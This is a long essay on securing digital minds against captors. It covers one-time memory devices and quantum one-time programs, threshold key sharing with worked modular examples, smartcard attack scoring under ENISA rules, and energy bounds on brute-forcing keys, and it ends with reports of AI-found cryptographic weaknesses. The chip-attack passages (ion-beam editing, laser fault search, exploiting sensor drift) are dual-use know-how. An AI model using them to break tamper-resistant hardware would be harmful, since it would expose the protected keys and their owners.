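Christiano uses devices of this kind to control a mind's progress without having to scramble a new circuit each time. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number n and two secrets, which are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1). The mind always has a list of the 100 devices it will use for its next step. The step then goes as follows:

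1. The holder supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the step after this one.
2. The mind's program puts all of this through a hash function and outputs a string of 100 bits.
3. The holder asks each current device for the secret that matches its bit in the string.
4. The program checks all 100 signatures and lets the mind advance.

Here is how two inputs might compare with only four devices:

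| | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for a greeting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bits for a threat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Once the holder has sent the greeting, device 2 has revealed its secret for 1 and device 4 its secret for 0. The threat requires the other secret from each, and neither device will reveal it. Any two different strings differ in at least one place, so a second input always needs the unrevealed secret from at least one device. The string also depends on the serial numbers of the fresh devices, because otherwise the holder could repeat the greeting with two sets of fresh devices and use each set for a different input at the next step.

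The holder could defeat this by finding two inputs with the same string. With 100 bits, that takes roughly 2^50 attempts, because the holder can vary the wording of both messages and look for any match. If the hash function is public, 10,000 computers, each making a billion attempts a second, would need about two minutes. With 256 devices per step, the same computers would need about a billion billion years.

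Using many devices also reduces the damage from breaking one. If the holder had obtained both secrets from 20 of the 256 devices, the strings for two inputs would still have to agree in the other 236 places, and finding two such inputs would take about 2^118 attempts. The holder would have to break 156 of the devices used for a single step to make the search as easy as it was with 100 unbroken ones. But whoever has the manufacturer's signing key can produce both secrets for every device.

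At one step a second, the mind would use 22 million devices a day. Each device needs to store only two signatures of perhaps 64 bytes each, so a year's supply would take about a terabyte and could share a few chips. But someone who broke into one of those chips might get the secrets for months of the mind's future steps.

Nobody seemed to have built one-time memories for practical use when the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote about them in the blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022). He describes approximating one with the chips, found in phones and cloud services, that erase a key after too many wrong passwords. One chip releases its secret for the password 0 and another for the password 1. Each allows a single guess, and the user doesn't know which is which. An honest user tries the same password on both, which unlocks only one. A cheat tries 0 on one chip and, if that works, 1 on the other,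 which yields both secrets half the time. The scheme therefore needs more chips to make cheating unlikely to succeed.

### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Quantum computers might make the sealed device unnecessary. A qubit, the quantum equivalent of a bit, can be in a superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. If a and b are real numbers, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b². The measurement leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, |0⟩ or |1⟩, so the original a and b are lost.

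According to the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose that one could, and that it turned |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that their effect on a superposition is the sum of their effects on its parts. The machine would therefore turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|00⟩ + b|11⟩. But two genuine copies would be

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩.

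The two results agree only if a or b is zero, in which case the qubit was an ordinary bit all along.

*Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent and Gutoski, 2012) reports a proof that storing a program in a quantum state isn't enough to make it run only once. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains how an attacker can reuse the program. The attacker runs it and measures only its answer. If the program always gives the same answer to that input, the measurement doesn't disturb the state, so the attacker can run the computation backwards and recover the original program.

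Christiano's quantum version leaves the mind on a classical computer and gives the holder a small quantum computer in place of the sealed device. It uses 100 hard-to-reverse functions, each of which gives the same result for two different inputs. The quantum computer's secret for each function is a superposition of those two inputs. Measuring it yields one input, but finding both is infeasible. Before the mind advances, its program sends encrypted instructions for turning the secrets into new ones. It then requires measurements that prove the change has happened and make it irreversible. To permit a copy, the program could expand the 100 secrets to 400, use 200 to check the work, and give each copy 100 of the rest.

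Christiano thought this had at least an 85 per cent chance of working, but called it a vague idea that needed expert analysis. It fails if the attacker can run the mind and its virtual home in superposition, because the attacker can then undo the whole step, including the measurements. Christiano expected quantum computers with quadrillions of qubits to exist eventually. Their owners could copy the mind freely, though the mind could still protect its older saved states by having the quantum computer destroy and replace its secret from time to time.

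Cryptographers have since worked out similar schemes in detail. In Stambler's *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025), each run of a one-time program produces the next one. The scheme assumes that nobody can query the scrambled program in superposition, much as Christiano's does. Liu, Raizes and colleagues drop that assumption in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) and use one-shot signatures, in which the signing key is a quantum state that can sign only one message. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) credits Shmueli and Zhandry with the first construction of such signatures.

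In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the user makes a fresh quantum key for each step and signs the next input with the current key. A scrambled program checks the signature, runs the step, and signs its new state together with the fresh key's serial number. Continuing from the same state with a different input would require using one key twice. This supports Christiano's guess that a chain of quantum secrets can replace trusted hardware. But the proof treats the scrambled program as a perfect black box, and the protection is useful only if the program's outputs are random enough.

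A mind's outputs might be partly predictable. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, note that if part of a random output is predictable, an attacker can extract that part for many inputs. Suppose a mind would word its reply differently each time but would always refuse a certain request. A holder with a large enough quantum computer could measure only whether it refused, undo the conversation and try another request.

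The quantum secret also has to survive while the mind is in storage. Stambler writes that current technology can't store a one-time program for days or weeks. His scheme avoids long storage by replacing the quantum state at every step, but it can't do that while the power is off. Combining a sealed device with a quantum state might be a compromise. In *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou, 2015), the sealed part has no changing memory, so it contains nothing for an attacker to rewind.

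### What the counter depends on

The counter is useless if the holder can edit the program that checks its signatures. The program therefore needs obfuscation, or sealed processors like those in the previous section. Christiano suggests reducing the overhead of obfuscation by running most of the computation under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Even then, he guesses the mind might run hundreds of times slower.

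A flaw in the virtual home's software could also leak the mind's code. Christiano worries about an attacker who sends trillions of malicious messages to find such a flaw. A working counter makes this harder, because the holder can't return the mind to a fresh state after each failure. But if the home's software is public, the holder can practise on a copy of it that doesn't contain the mind.

None of this protects copies of the mind made before it had a counter. A laboratory might still have the original brain scan, and a company might have an artificial mind's weights on a backup drive. In the quantum version, someone with a copy from before the set-up could make many more and set each one up separately. The mind's friends would have to find and destroy all such copies, and they could never be sure they had found every one.

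Even if everything works, the holder can stop the mind, delete it or leave it without messages. They can also lie to it, threaten it or try to talk it into revealing its own code. But they get only one attempt at each conversation, and the mind remembers the previous ones. A patient holder could train an imitation on the mind's replies, then rehearse on the imitation before speaking to the real mind.

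### Breaking a single counter

A holder who extracts the signing key from Christiano's device can sign any input with any number. They can then return the mind to any state they have saved and run as many versions of it as their computers allow. They still can't read or edit the mind, because the key that encrypts its state is stored elsewhere. Other minds remain safe if every device has its own key.

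The holder may be able to defeat the counter without the key. Faults that make other chips skip an instruction could make this device sign an input without raising the counter, and the holder could then have it sign a different input with the same number. The device should therefore raise the counter, and check that it has risen, before signing anything.

Using one fixed signing key would also put the mind's past at risk. A holder could save the mind's encrypted state every day for twenty years, then break the device and restart the mind from any of those days. To prevent this, the device could use a forward-secure signature scheme, replacing its signing key after every step and erasing the old one. A single public key can check the signatures from all the successive private keys. Someone who broke the device at step one billion could then make new versions of the mind from that step onwards,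 but couldn't sign a different input for any earlier step.

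## Backups and split keys when erasure destroys a mind

In July 2009 the operators of Germany's electronic health card lost their root key, which signed the certificates for all the cards. The hardware security module that held the key had failed. Gutmann (2009) reported in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss* that nobody could then sign new certificates or revoke old ones. Kelm (2009), replying on the same mailing list, added that the operators kept calling it a test system with only a few hundred test cards.

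If a key is erased, a card issuer can make a new one and issue new cards, and a bank can reload the erased key from its safe. But a new key can't decrypt a mind that was encrypted with the old one, so erasing the only copy of the key kills the mind.

### What an alarm can erase

How much a mind loses depends on what the alarm erases and on whether its friends have a backup they can use.

| Erased | With a backup | Without a backup |
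|---|---|---|
| Running state | The mind restarts from its last saved state and loses everything since | Only the original scan or trained weights remain, with no memory of its life since |
| Master key | The mind restarts from a copy whose key survives elsewhere | The encrypted mind is still on the drives, but nobody can read it |
| Every copy | The erasure includes the backups | Nothing remains to restore |

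A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and makes a backup once a day could lose almost three years of experience.

Whether the restarted mind is the same person is a philosophical question. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that a brain emulation can count as survival for the person it emulates, much as waking from a coma does. They also think moving a mind between computers can satisfy its interest in surviving. Neither proposal quite covers a restart from an old backup, which lacks the last part of the mind's life.

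If a counter prevents rewinds, a backup has to catch up by replaying every signed input since it was made. A reader commenting on *Secure homes for digital people* pointed out that friends probably wouldn't have the inputs from a mind's time in captivity, which would make the backup useless. Trusted people could be allowed to declare the original lost and start the backup on new inputs. But the reader wondered whether anyone would be happy to go back to who they were ten years ago. The friends might also be wrong that the original is lost, since they would hear nothing from it whether it had been erased or was being held captive.

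### Backups as targets and alarms as weapons

Each backup that survives a false alarm gives a thief another place to try. If five sites each have the whole key, and thieves have a 1 per cent chance of success at each, they have a 4.9 per cent chance of getting it from at least one.

Apple faced a version of this problem when it began storing backups of its customers' passwords. CircleID's *Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016) accepted that Apple had good business reasons but called the design a serious risk, which might show that backup keys are too dangerous to keep. Apple protects the backups with a cluster of hardware security modules and has destroyed the access cards that would let its administrators change the modules' software. If anyone tries to change the software or reach the cluster's private key, the cluster deletes that key. Every customer who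 depends on the cluster then gets a message that their backup is gone.

Most of those customers would still have their passwords on their phones. If the cluster held the only keys to a thousand minds, a burglar who accidentally triggered the erasure could kill them all.

Killing a mind this way is much easier than stealing it, because the attacker only has to damage the tamper mesh, not get past it. A drill or a can of freezing spray might be enough. The attacker could also threaten to do this and demand a ransom. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its production. A rival who wants the computers but not the minds would be content to have the keys erased.

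### Whether a captive mind should be erased

Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, discusses a warning by the science fiction writer Nigel Seel that people lose control of their minds once they let someone scan their brains. Prisco takes from Richard Morgan's novels the idea of a "virtual hell", in which a sadist tortures thousands of copies of someone forever, and accepts that uploading would make this possible. Like Seel, he would want his own upload to have "a self-erase function in case it gets stolen". (He would still take the risk of uploading.)

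Bostrom and Shulman write that stealing a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping. They also warn that someone with an exact copy could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the results against "an entire copy clan", meaning all the copies of the same mind. They don't say whether a stolen mind should erase itself, but erasing a captive would also protect its copies. They hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. On that view, a captive's suffering counts in full even if a backup is living happily elsewhere.

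Bostrom and Shulman also recommend storing enough information about the most advanced current AI systems to reconstruct them later, so that people could one day revive them and improve their lives. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each instance when they end it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the cost of running the AI on this might be reasonable. The advice is for developers, who aren't torturing the AI, so it doesn't automatically apply to a mind held by a sadist. But the reason behind it still applies, because somebody might rescue a captive mind after fifty years, but only if nobody has erased it.

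Readers of *Secure homes for digital people* argued about a related case, in which a protected mind refuses to run on the holder's terms. One worried that the holder would have no reason to keep the mind and would delete it. Protection would then help only against people willing to enslave a mind but not to halt it painlessly and permanently, and the reader doubted there were many. The reply was that such a holder wouldn't bother to run the mind at all, that death might be better than slavery and torture, and that anyone who disagreed could leave their own program unprotected. The first reader conceded that protection would at least ruin the business of a cheap hosting company that secretly put its tenants to work.

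The threat of erasure could plausibly deter thieves who want to exploit a mind and know beforehand that it will erase itself, but it won't deter people who want the mind dead. The choice between death and captivity also depends on who the captor is and how long the captivity might last, and an alarm can't detect either. It seems best for the mind to decide in advance, and Christiano's list of what a digital person should control includes pausing oneself permanently. The decision is much easier if there is a backup that its holder can't read, because erasure then destroys only some memories and one captive instance, and the mind continues.

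### Splitting a key with a polynomial

The friends can store the encrypted backup almost anywhere, in as many copies as they like, as long as its key is safe. Threshold sharing splits the key into n shares. Any t of them can rebuild the key, and fewer than t reveal nothing about it.

The usual method comes from Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret*. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. If any three of five shares should be enough, the friends choose

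f(x) = s + ax + bx²,

where s is the secret and a and b are random. They do all the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Site 1 receives f(1), site 2 receives f(2), and so on. The secret is f(0), which no site receives.

For example, let the prime be 17 and the secret 7, with a = 4 and b = 2. The five shares are then 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. Sites 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret with the formula

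s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 39 − 18 + 3 = 24,

which leaves 7 when divided by 17.

A thief with only the first two shares can work out that the secret is 21 plus the third share, again modulo 17. But the third share could equally be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. More computing power doesn't help, because the two shares contain no information about the secret. Splitting a real key works the same way, with a prime larger than 2^256.

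Shamir's abstract describes key management that still works when accidents destroy half the pieces and thieves obtain all but one of the rest. Suppose a key is split into five shares, any three of which can recover it. If a fire destroyed two shares and thieves read another two, the owners could still recover the key from the three that survived, while the thieves would learn nothing about it.

People have used the method for valuable keys. In the thread about the German health card, Schiller (2009) described how he and his colleagues protected the root key for American universities. They loaded it into two security modules and also split it among five people, any three of whom could restore it. Each person got a CD with thousands of copies of their tiny share and the source code for recombining the shares. The group was supposed to check every few years that the CDs were still readable,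 and Schiller admitted that a check was probably due.

Requiring too many parts of a split key can be as bad as having no backup. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, held an election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decrypting the votes required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. As Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the society had to void the election and run it again, this time requiring only two of the three parts. A commenter on his blog objected that two trustees could now conspire to decrypt the votes, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

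### Refreshing the shares

Yung had helped to invent a way of replacing lost shares thirty years before he lost his key. The 1995 paper *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues including Yung, deals with secrets that have to last a long time. Over decades, thieves might break into one site after another until they had enough shares to reconstruct the secret. The paper proposes regularly replacing all the shares without changing the secret.

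To do this, the sites add a second random polynomial whose value at 0 is zero. In the example, they might add 5x + x²:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Value of 5x + x², modulo 17 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| New share | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The new shares from sites 1, 2 and 3 give 6 − 9 + 10 = 7, the same secret as before. But a thief who combines the old shares from sites 1 and 2 with the new one from site 3 gets 39 − 18 + 10 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 17, instead of 7.

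The sites create the second polynomial together. Each site chooses its own polynomial, sends every other site the value meant for it, and adds up the values it receives. A dishonest site could ruin the secret by using a polynomial that isn't zero at 0, so each site also publishes check values that let the others detect this. If a site loses its share, the others can help it recompute that share without learning it or revealing their own. A false alarm at one site therefore does no lasting harm, as long as at least three good shares remain.

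A patient holder could exploit weaknesses in this method. Herzberg and colleagues encrypt the values that the sites send one another, but a holder could record those messages for years, later break the encryption, and use them to bring shares stolen at different times up to date. The simpler of their two kinds of check value also protects the secret only if a mathematical problem is hard to solve, while the other kind reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power the holder has. For a mind's key, the friends should choose the second kind, and perhaps send the updates by courier.

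Each site also has to erase its old share completely, which remanence can make difficult. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues note in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* (2026) that refreshing can't work on classical computers if the old shares survive. They show that quantum computers could avoid the problem with one-shot signatures, which use quantum keys that can each sign only one message.

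### A deadline for the holder

Suppose that between one refresh and the next, thieves have a 1 per cent chance of capturing any given site's share, and that each site's fate is independent of the others'. The chance that they capture at least three of the five is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three sites out of five. If false alarms erase each share with the same probability, the chance that the friends lose the key is also about 1 in 100,000, because they lose it when three shares disappear.

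| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the key | Chance that false alarms destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| One site has the key | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Five sites each have the whole key | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five shares, all necessary | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |
| Three shares, any two sufficient | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Five shares, any three sufficient | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

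Much of this security comes from refreshing the shares. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret has to last five years, and weekly refreshes give an attacker one week instead of five years to break into enough sites. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of being captured each week, thieves who could keep collecting shares for five years would have a more than 99 per cent chance of getting three. With weekly refreshes, and friends who replace every captured site, the chance over the same five years is about 0.26 per cent.

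An attacker who seized one device and took twenty years to open it would find a share that had stopped being useful within a week of the seizure. To get the key, they would have to seize and open three devices before the next refresh. This protection depends on the other sites noticing the seizure and excluding the stolen device, because a device that still takes part in refreshes receives a new share every week.

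### Five copies of the same flaw

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on the sites failing independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same security module. Suppose the 1 per cent chance of capture is the product of a 10 per cent chance of seizing the device and a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's method of opening it works. With identical modules, the method probably works on all of them or on none. If it works, each seized device yields its share, and the chance of getting at least three shares is 0.86 per cent. Multiplying that by the 10 per cent chance that the method works gives 0.086 per cent, or about 1 in 1,200. The key is therefore 87 times as likely to be stolen, even though the chance of capture at each site is still 1 per cent.

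False alarms can have a common cause too. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty software update makes all five modules erase their shares before the next refresh, the friends' risk of losing the key is at least 1 in 1,000, however reliable the modules are otherwise.

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their products differ internally. heise's *Digital Health* covers the replacement of German health cards from two providers. Both providers' cards had the same flaw, which left them open to EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on a software library from the chip maker Infineon. The attack required the card, its PIN and special equipment, and a court found no acute danger.

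The friends could use three unrelated designs, with no more than two sites sharing a design, so that a flaw in one design would expose at most two shares. They could also use many more modules. *SafetyPin*, by Dauterman and Corrigan-Gibbs, describes a phone backup system that spreads trust over a cluster of security modules and still protects the data if an attacker compromises many of them. The sites should also be in different countries, because one government could seize every device in its territory at once.

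### After the alarm

Splitting the key doesn't protect a running mind, because its computer needs the whole master key to decrypt it. The computer's tamper mesh and alarm still have to protect the mind while it runs. But if five distant sites hold shares of the same master key, the alarm can erase the computer's copy without killing the mind. After a false alarm, the friends inspect the machine, three sites supply their shares to restore the key, and the mind loses only what it hadn't saved. If somebody has stolen the machine, the sites withhold their shares from it, and the friends start an encrypted backup on another machine. The designer can therefore make the alarm very sensitive.

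The sites could also jointly sign a declaration that the original is lost, which would let a backup start under a new counter. Herzberg and colleagues describe how sites can use their shares to compute something together, such as a signature, without assembling the key in one place.

This gives the people who run the sites a lot of power. Any three of them can restore the mind or secretly copy it. If any three erase their shares while the mind isn't running, nobody can ever start it again.

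## What a more capable attacker gains from unlimited time

Distant sites can withhold their shares of a mind's key from a thief, but the thief still has the seized machine and can work on it for as long as they like. People who certify smartcards take time into account when they rate a chip by what its easiest known attack requires.

European laboratories working under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying the security of products, score attacks with the points system in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the final text of version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies (ENISA, 2025).

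### Scoring an attack

Evaluators score each attack twice. The identification score covers inventing the attack and proving it works. The exploitation score covers repeating it on another device using the inventor's written instructions. A chip gets the top rating, "High", if its easiest attack scores 31 points or more in total, and no rating if that attack scores 15 or less.

Suppose a team wants the key from a smartcard with a sensing shield, and uses an ion beam to reach the wires underneath while the card is off. Developing the attack takes over a month, uses up about 20 cards, and requires experts in both reverse engineering and chip editing. The ion-beam machine costs over €200,000, which puts it in the "bespoke" class. The team needs only public information about the design. Once the attack is developed, one expert can repeat it in less than a week.

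| Factor | Possible points, identification | Possible points, exploitation | Ion-beam attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 6 | 0 to 10 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 | 7 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 | 0 + 0 |
| Number of samples | 0 to 3 | 0 to 6 | 1 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 to 7 | 0 to 8 | 5 + 6 |
| Special test samples | 0 to 9 | Not allowed | 0 |
| Total | | | 18 + 14 = 32 |

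On these figures, the chip barely earns the top rating. A real laboratory might score some of this differently, and the chip's developer could challenge the result.

If an attacker has unlimited time and superhuman skill, the points for time and expertise no longer count. The score then falls from 32 to 12, which is too low for any rating.

A harder attack wouldn't change this result much. Equipment can add at most 15 points, for an attack that needs several kinds of bespoke machine. So if an attack needs only public information and fewer than ten samples, equipment can't lift the chip above "no rating" once time and expertise add no points. The one exception is packaging that is unusually hard to remove, which can add up to six points.

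Secret design information can help an attacker further, but one with enough time can often work it out from the chip. Vijayakumar and colleagues expect such an attacker to understand the design despite scattered logic and dummy wires, because everything the designer did is visible. Camouflaged transistors are harder to recognise, but that may change as instruments improve.

### How a mind's key differs from a bank card's

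The longest period with its own score is "over four months", so an attack that takes forty years scores the same as one that takes five months, unless the evaluators judge it impractical. As a general guide, ENISA considers an attack impractical once it takes three to five years, which is when card issuers normally replace a generation of cards.

ENISA prefers to decide case by case, and gives two examples. If a card has its own key, and the issuer cancels that key within days of hearing that the card is lost, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card contains a key shared by the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. A mind's key is more like the shared key, because nobody can cancel it. The mind's friends can encrypt their own copies with a new key, but the old key will always open the holder's copy.

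Sample scoring has the opposite bias: it makes a mind look easier to steal than it is. An attack that uses up fewer than ten samples gets no points for them, which is reasonable for bank cards, since a criminal who ruins eight cards can try a ninth. But the key to a mind may exist in only one module. An attack that destroys eight devices for every one it opens would score zero for samples, even though it would fail against the mind eight times out of nine.

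### One attempt at a live module

While the module is sealed and has power, the holder's work has two parts, much as the evaluators' scores do. The holder can first develop the attack using identical modules bought elsewhere, ruining as many as necessary. They then have to carry it out on the module that contains the key, where tripping the alarm erases the key.

Practice makes some attacks much easier. To find a weak spot with a laser, an attacker has to try many combinations of beam width, energy, position and timing. If the chip disables itself whenever it detects an attack, the search is slow and uses up many chips. Evaluators can avoid this by starting with "open samples", units that run any test program the evaluator chooses. They can scan these quickly without risking their destruction, then make the final adjustments on the real product.

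An attack can score up to nine points for needing open samples, because manufacturers guard them. ENISA also warns about "sibling products", similar chips sold with fewer defences. A very capable holder might not need either, since they could reverse-engineer the module and build their own test version.

The holder also learns from practice how reliable the attack is. If they open a number of practice modules without a failure, they can calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

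| Practice modules opened without a failure | Failure rate that the holder can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26 per cent |
| 30 | Above 10 per cent |
| 100 | Above 3 per cent |
| 300 | Above 1 per cent |

A patient attacker who holds the hardware can keep practising until the remaining risk is acceptable. An attacker who is impatient, or who expects the mind's friends to obtain a court order, has to make the attempt while the risk is still higher than that.

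The manufacturer could make practice harder by producing very few modules. ENISA's formula for the number of samples at which developing an attack becomes impractical is n / (1 + (log n)²), where n is the number of products made. This gives 1,025 samples for 20,000 products and 20 samples for 100. A holder who somehow got 20 of those 100 modules and opened them all still couldn't rule out a 14 per cent chance of failure on the real one. But scarcity won't stop a holder who can manufacture accurate replicas. The owners of the other modules would also have to destroy retired modules instead of selling them.

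### When the battery runs down

If the module needs a battery to preserve its key, a holder who waits too long may lose the key. The holder can keep replacing the battery if it is outside the tamper mesh, so a designer who expects a hostile holder could seal it inside and power the key memory and alarms only from there. A battery storing three watt-hours and supplying 30 microwatts would last about 11 years if its own leakage were negligible. After that the key would be lost, however good the holder's tools had become. If the mind's friends still had the module, they would have moved the key to a new one before then.

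The holder may also lose the key while waiting. If a component failure or a false alarm has a 1 per cent chance of erasing the key in any year, the chance of losing it over 50 years is 39 per cent. The holder has to weigh this risk against the prospect of better tools.

Ageing can also help the attacker. ENISA lists three ways to overcome a chip's sensors: disconnect them, change how they behave, or find a gap in what they cover. A sensor's behaviour may also change with age. If a temperature sensor drifts until it reads 20 degrees too warm, the holder can chill the memory 20 degrees further before the alarm goes off. The module should therefore test its sensors regularly and treat a failed test as an attack, although this creates another way for it to destroy its key by mistake.

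A module that derives its key from its own material gives an attacker more time, because it has no battery to run down. The material may eventually change too much for the error correction to recover the key, but the designer will have tried to delay that as long as possible.

### When only the encrypted mind is left

Once the key is gone and no copy or trace of it survives, skill at opening chips no longer helps. The holder still has the drives containing the encrypted mind, but has to break the cipher to read it. With unlimited time, the obvious method is to try every key.

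Physics puts a price on this for an ordinary computer. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. An ordinary computer constantly erases bits as it overwrites old results with new ones. The coldest surroundings it could use without refrigeration are in deep space, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. There, each erasure costs at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules.

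Suppose the holder's computer erases only one bit for each key it tries, far fewer than any real computer does. Trying all 2^256 keys would take about 3 × 10^54 joules. That is the energy from converting the entire mass of some 17 million suns, or the total output of about 25 billion stars like the sun over ten billion years. On average, the holder would find the right key halfway through, after using half that energy.

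This isn't strictly impossible for an attacker who controls a galaxy. The energy needed also falls as the universe expands and cools. An attacker who waited over 100 billion years, until space was a thousand times colder, would need only a thousandth as much.

A 128-bit key is much less safe. Erasing 2^128 bits, one for each possible key, takes at least 9 × 10^15 joules in deep space, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in roughly 100 days. No existing computer comes close to that efficiency, but a superintelligent engineer might build one that does.

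### Reversible and quantum computers

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase anything. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation in steps it can later run backwards. A reversible key-searching machine would decrypt a piece of the mind's data with one key, record whether the result made sense, undo the calculation and try the next key. In principle it could recover nearly all the energy it used.

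Real reversible circuits would lose some energy, but they generally lose less per step the more slowly they run. An attacker with unlimited time could therefore save energy by going slowly, but the number of keys would still be a problem. If a trillion trillion machines each tried a trillion keys a second, they would need about 4 × 10^33 years to try all 2^256 keys.

A quantum computer could find a key in fewer steps. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search N possibilities in about 0.8 × √N steps, which is about 0.8 × 2^128 for a 256-bit key. The search starts with a superposition of all the keys, and each step slightly increases the chance that a measurement will give the right one.

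| Search | Steps | Least energy at one erasure per step, in deep space |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key, ordinary computer | 2^128 | 9 × 10^15 joules |
| 256-bit key, ordinary computer | 2^256 | 3 × 10^54 joules |
| 256-bit key, quantum computer | 0.8 × 2^128 | 7 × 10^15 joules |
| 512-bit key, quantum computer | 0.8 × 2^256 | 2 × 10^54 joules |

The energy argument is therefore a much weaker reason to think a 256-bit key is safe from a quantum computer. A quantum computer's calculation steps are reversible, but correcting its errors means erasing information, so it would still use energy, and in practice far more than one erasure per step requires.

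Grover's method is also hard to speed up with more machines, because each step builds on the one before. A million quantum computers finish only a thousand times sooner than one. At a billion steps a second, a single machine would need 8 × 10^21 years to find a 256-bit key, and a trillion trillion machines would still need about eight billion years.

If that isn't reassuring enough, the designer can use a 512-bit key, for example by encrypting the mind twice with unrelated ciphers and a separate 256-bit key for each. The module would then have to erase 64 bytes instead of 32, which would hardly slow it down. Using two ciphers also provides some protection against a more serious danger, a flaw in one of them.

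These figures apply only to an attacker who has no better method than trying keys. A mathematical shortcut could reduce the work to almost nothing, and the attacker would then not need the energy of 17 million suns. Nobody has proved that AES, or any other practical cipher with a short key, has no such shortcut. Cryptographers trust AES because they have tried for decades to break it and failed, but this is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would fail than that other cryptographers would.

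One cipher, the one-time pad, has been proven unbreakable by any amount of mathematics or computing. It combines the data with a random key of the same length, used only once. But the key would be as large as the mind, so erasing it in an emergency would take as long as erasing the mind. The friends could get similar protection for a backup by splitting the mind itself into shares, instead of encrypting it and splitting the key, but each share would be as large as the mind.

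### The weaknesses found in 2026

AI systems have begun to find flaws in real cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

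The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings also don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Three days before the announcement, the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices acknowledged discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It also told them to remove several unapproved methods, including some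 that websites commonly use.

The public still doesn't know how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the flaws break them completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

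Anthropic also published four papers on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The companies say these papers are unrelated to the secret weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack both standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The new attack isn't practical because it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. According to Johnson, the NSA has announced no plans to abandon ML-KEM.

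The secret weaknesses probably don't directly affect a mind encrypted with AES, which isn't a public-key method. The companies recommend the post-quantum standards as the remedy, and those standards replace public-key methods, in which one key is public and the other secret. The weaknesses are therefore presumably in older public-key methods, though the companies haven't confirmed this.

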